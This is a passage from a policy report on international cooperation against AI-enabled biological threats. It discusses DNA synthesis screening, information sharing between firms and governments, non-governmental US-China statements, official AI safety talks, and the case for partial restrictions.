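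Detection would depend on combining weak signals. An AI company may see an odd series of questions, a DNA supplier may receive an unusual order, and an equipment seller may have a customer with no obvious laboratory. Each event has many innocent explanations, but together they may justify an investigation. RAND proposes a central system for sharing such information, which no company could provide alone.

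The argument is sound, but pooled warnings would face several of the same obstacles as enforcement. Companies would have to agree on what counts as a suspicious event. They would need legal protection for sharing customers' data and possibly trade secrets, and scientists wrongly flagged by the system would need a way to clear their names. It is also hard to imagine Chinese suppliers sending customer records to a centre in Washington, or American suppliers sending theirs to Beijing.

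INHR recommends that each government name one official contact for AI and biological security and share information about threats with other governments. This could offer a way around the last problem, because each country could then pool its own companies' signals and pass on only the warnings that matter abroad.

### Unofficial agreement across borders

INHR, a non-profit with offices in Geneva, runs the dialogue jointly with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank. They began it mainly to discuss military AI, and a working group took up biology in May 2024. The group's 20 recommendations have endorsers from China, Russia, India and the United States, including Tianjin University's biosafety centre, St Petersburg State University and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. CNAS helped draft the recommendations but has a policy of not endorsing such texts.

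The endorsers asked governments to adopt screening policies for DNA suppliers, their customers and the makers of synthesis machines. They were more cautious about AI, asking governments only to "consider" whether to limit access to the weights of models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data, and whether to mandate good practice where competition keeps companies from adopting it voluntarily.

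In February 2026, two non-governmental arms control groups, the American Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA), issued a *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation*. The statement calls for mandatory screening of both DNA orders and customers, "aligned with respective domestic laws and practices". This qualification makes agreement easier but leaves open whether the two countries' rules would match. NTI and CACDA also called for joint assessment of new biological risks and shared standards for overseeing dual-use research.

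Scientists made a similar request in London in April at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading researchers from China and Western countries, including Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility for coordination and called compulsory DNA screening an "immediate priority". Tsinghua AIR, a research institute at Tsinghua University, reproduces their statement in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

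The signatories asked for stronger legal commitments on cyberattacks than on biology. They wanted governments and developers to agree on a "legal compact" that set thresholds for testing and delayed release of models with dangerous cyber abilities. For biology, they proposed graded oversight, like the safety levels used for laboratories, and early access for authorities to risky models so that developers would not judge the danger alone. They also asked developers of open-weight models to filter dangerous biological knowledge out of training data, but accepted that this would only slow its spread.

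The London scientists and the two arms control groups both concentrated on terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors. They could probably agree mainly because this focus avoids the question of whether any government has a secret weapons programme, which has divided the members of the Biological Weapons Convention for decades. But their proposals therefore offer little protection against states, which have the most resources and are the least likely to be deterred by a DNA supplier's questions.

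### Official talks between the United States and China

The United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to begin a new round of talks on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). In September, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after another meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reported that China described dialogue with the United States as an "important pathway" for advancing AI.

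American treasury secretary Scott Bessent set out the aims before a third meeting, in Shenzhen in November: to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and create a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. He did not list biology, but the testing exchange could include it, and the incident channel could carry a warning about a suspicious DNA order.

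The results so far concern military AI. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA notes that neither government put this in a written statement. At the same gathering, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A binding joint limit on biological models therefore looks unlikely for now, though both governments could still adopt similar domestic rules.

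Former American officials who support the talks told Chow that the meetings would give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. That may help win support for the talks in the United States, but it also gives China a reason to reveal as little as possible. Biology may be a better subject than most for building trust. R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in unofficial talks between the two countries, discussed their shared concern about AI-enabled biological risks in Brookings' *From Geneva*.

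### The case for partial restrictions

Those who favour acting before every country agrees point out that a restriction can be useful without stopping everyone. People with little money, no laboratory and few contacts may give up at the first refusal or never ask. AI might also help these people most, since state programmes already have experts.

IFP compares DNA screening with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that let American police track stolen cars. Thieves could not tell which cars had one, and thefts fell sharply in cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2% of cars carried it. A malicious buyer who cannot tell which suppliers screen faces a similar risk. The comparison is imperfect because a DNA supplier may advertise that it screens, whereas LoJack was hidden. LoJack also led police to the thief, which screening could do only if suppliers had to keep records and report suspicious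 orders.

Participants at the Livermore workshop thought that a usable biological weapon would remain too difficult for individuals and small apocalyptic groups, because an attacker must also store, transport and deliver the agent. Larger terrorist groups might manage it, but nearly all prefer explosives, which bring immediate attention to their cause. But Buchanan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a good explanation for why biological attacks have been so rare, so it is risky to assume that they will stay rare as the technology improves.

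If these views are right, a government benefits from requiring screening even while some foreign suppliers are not covered. Screening makes an attack harder for the least capable people at home and adds to the coverage that other countries need, but the government cannot expect it to stop a hostile state.
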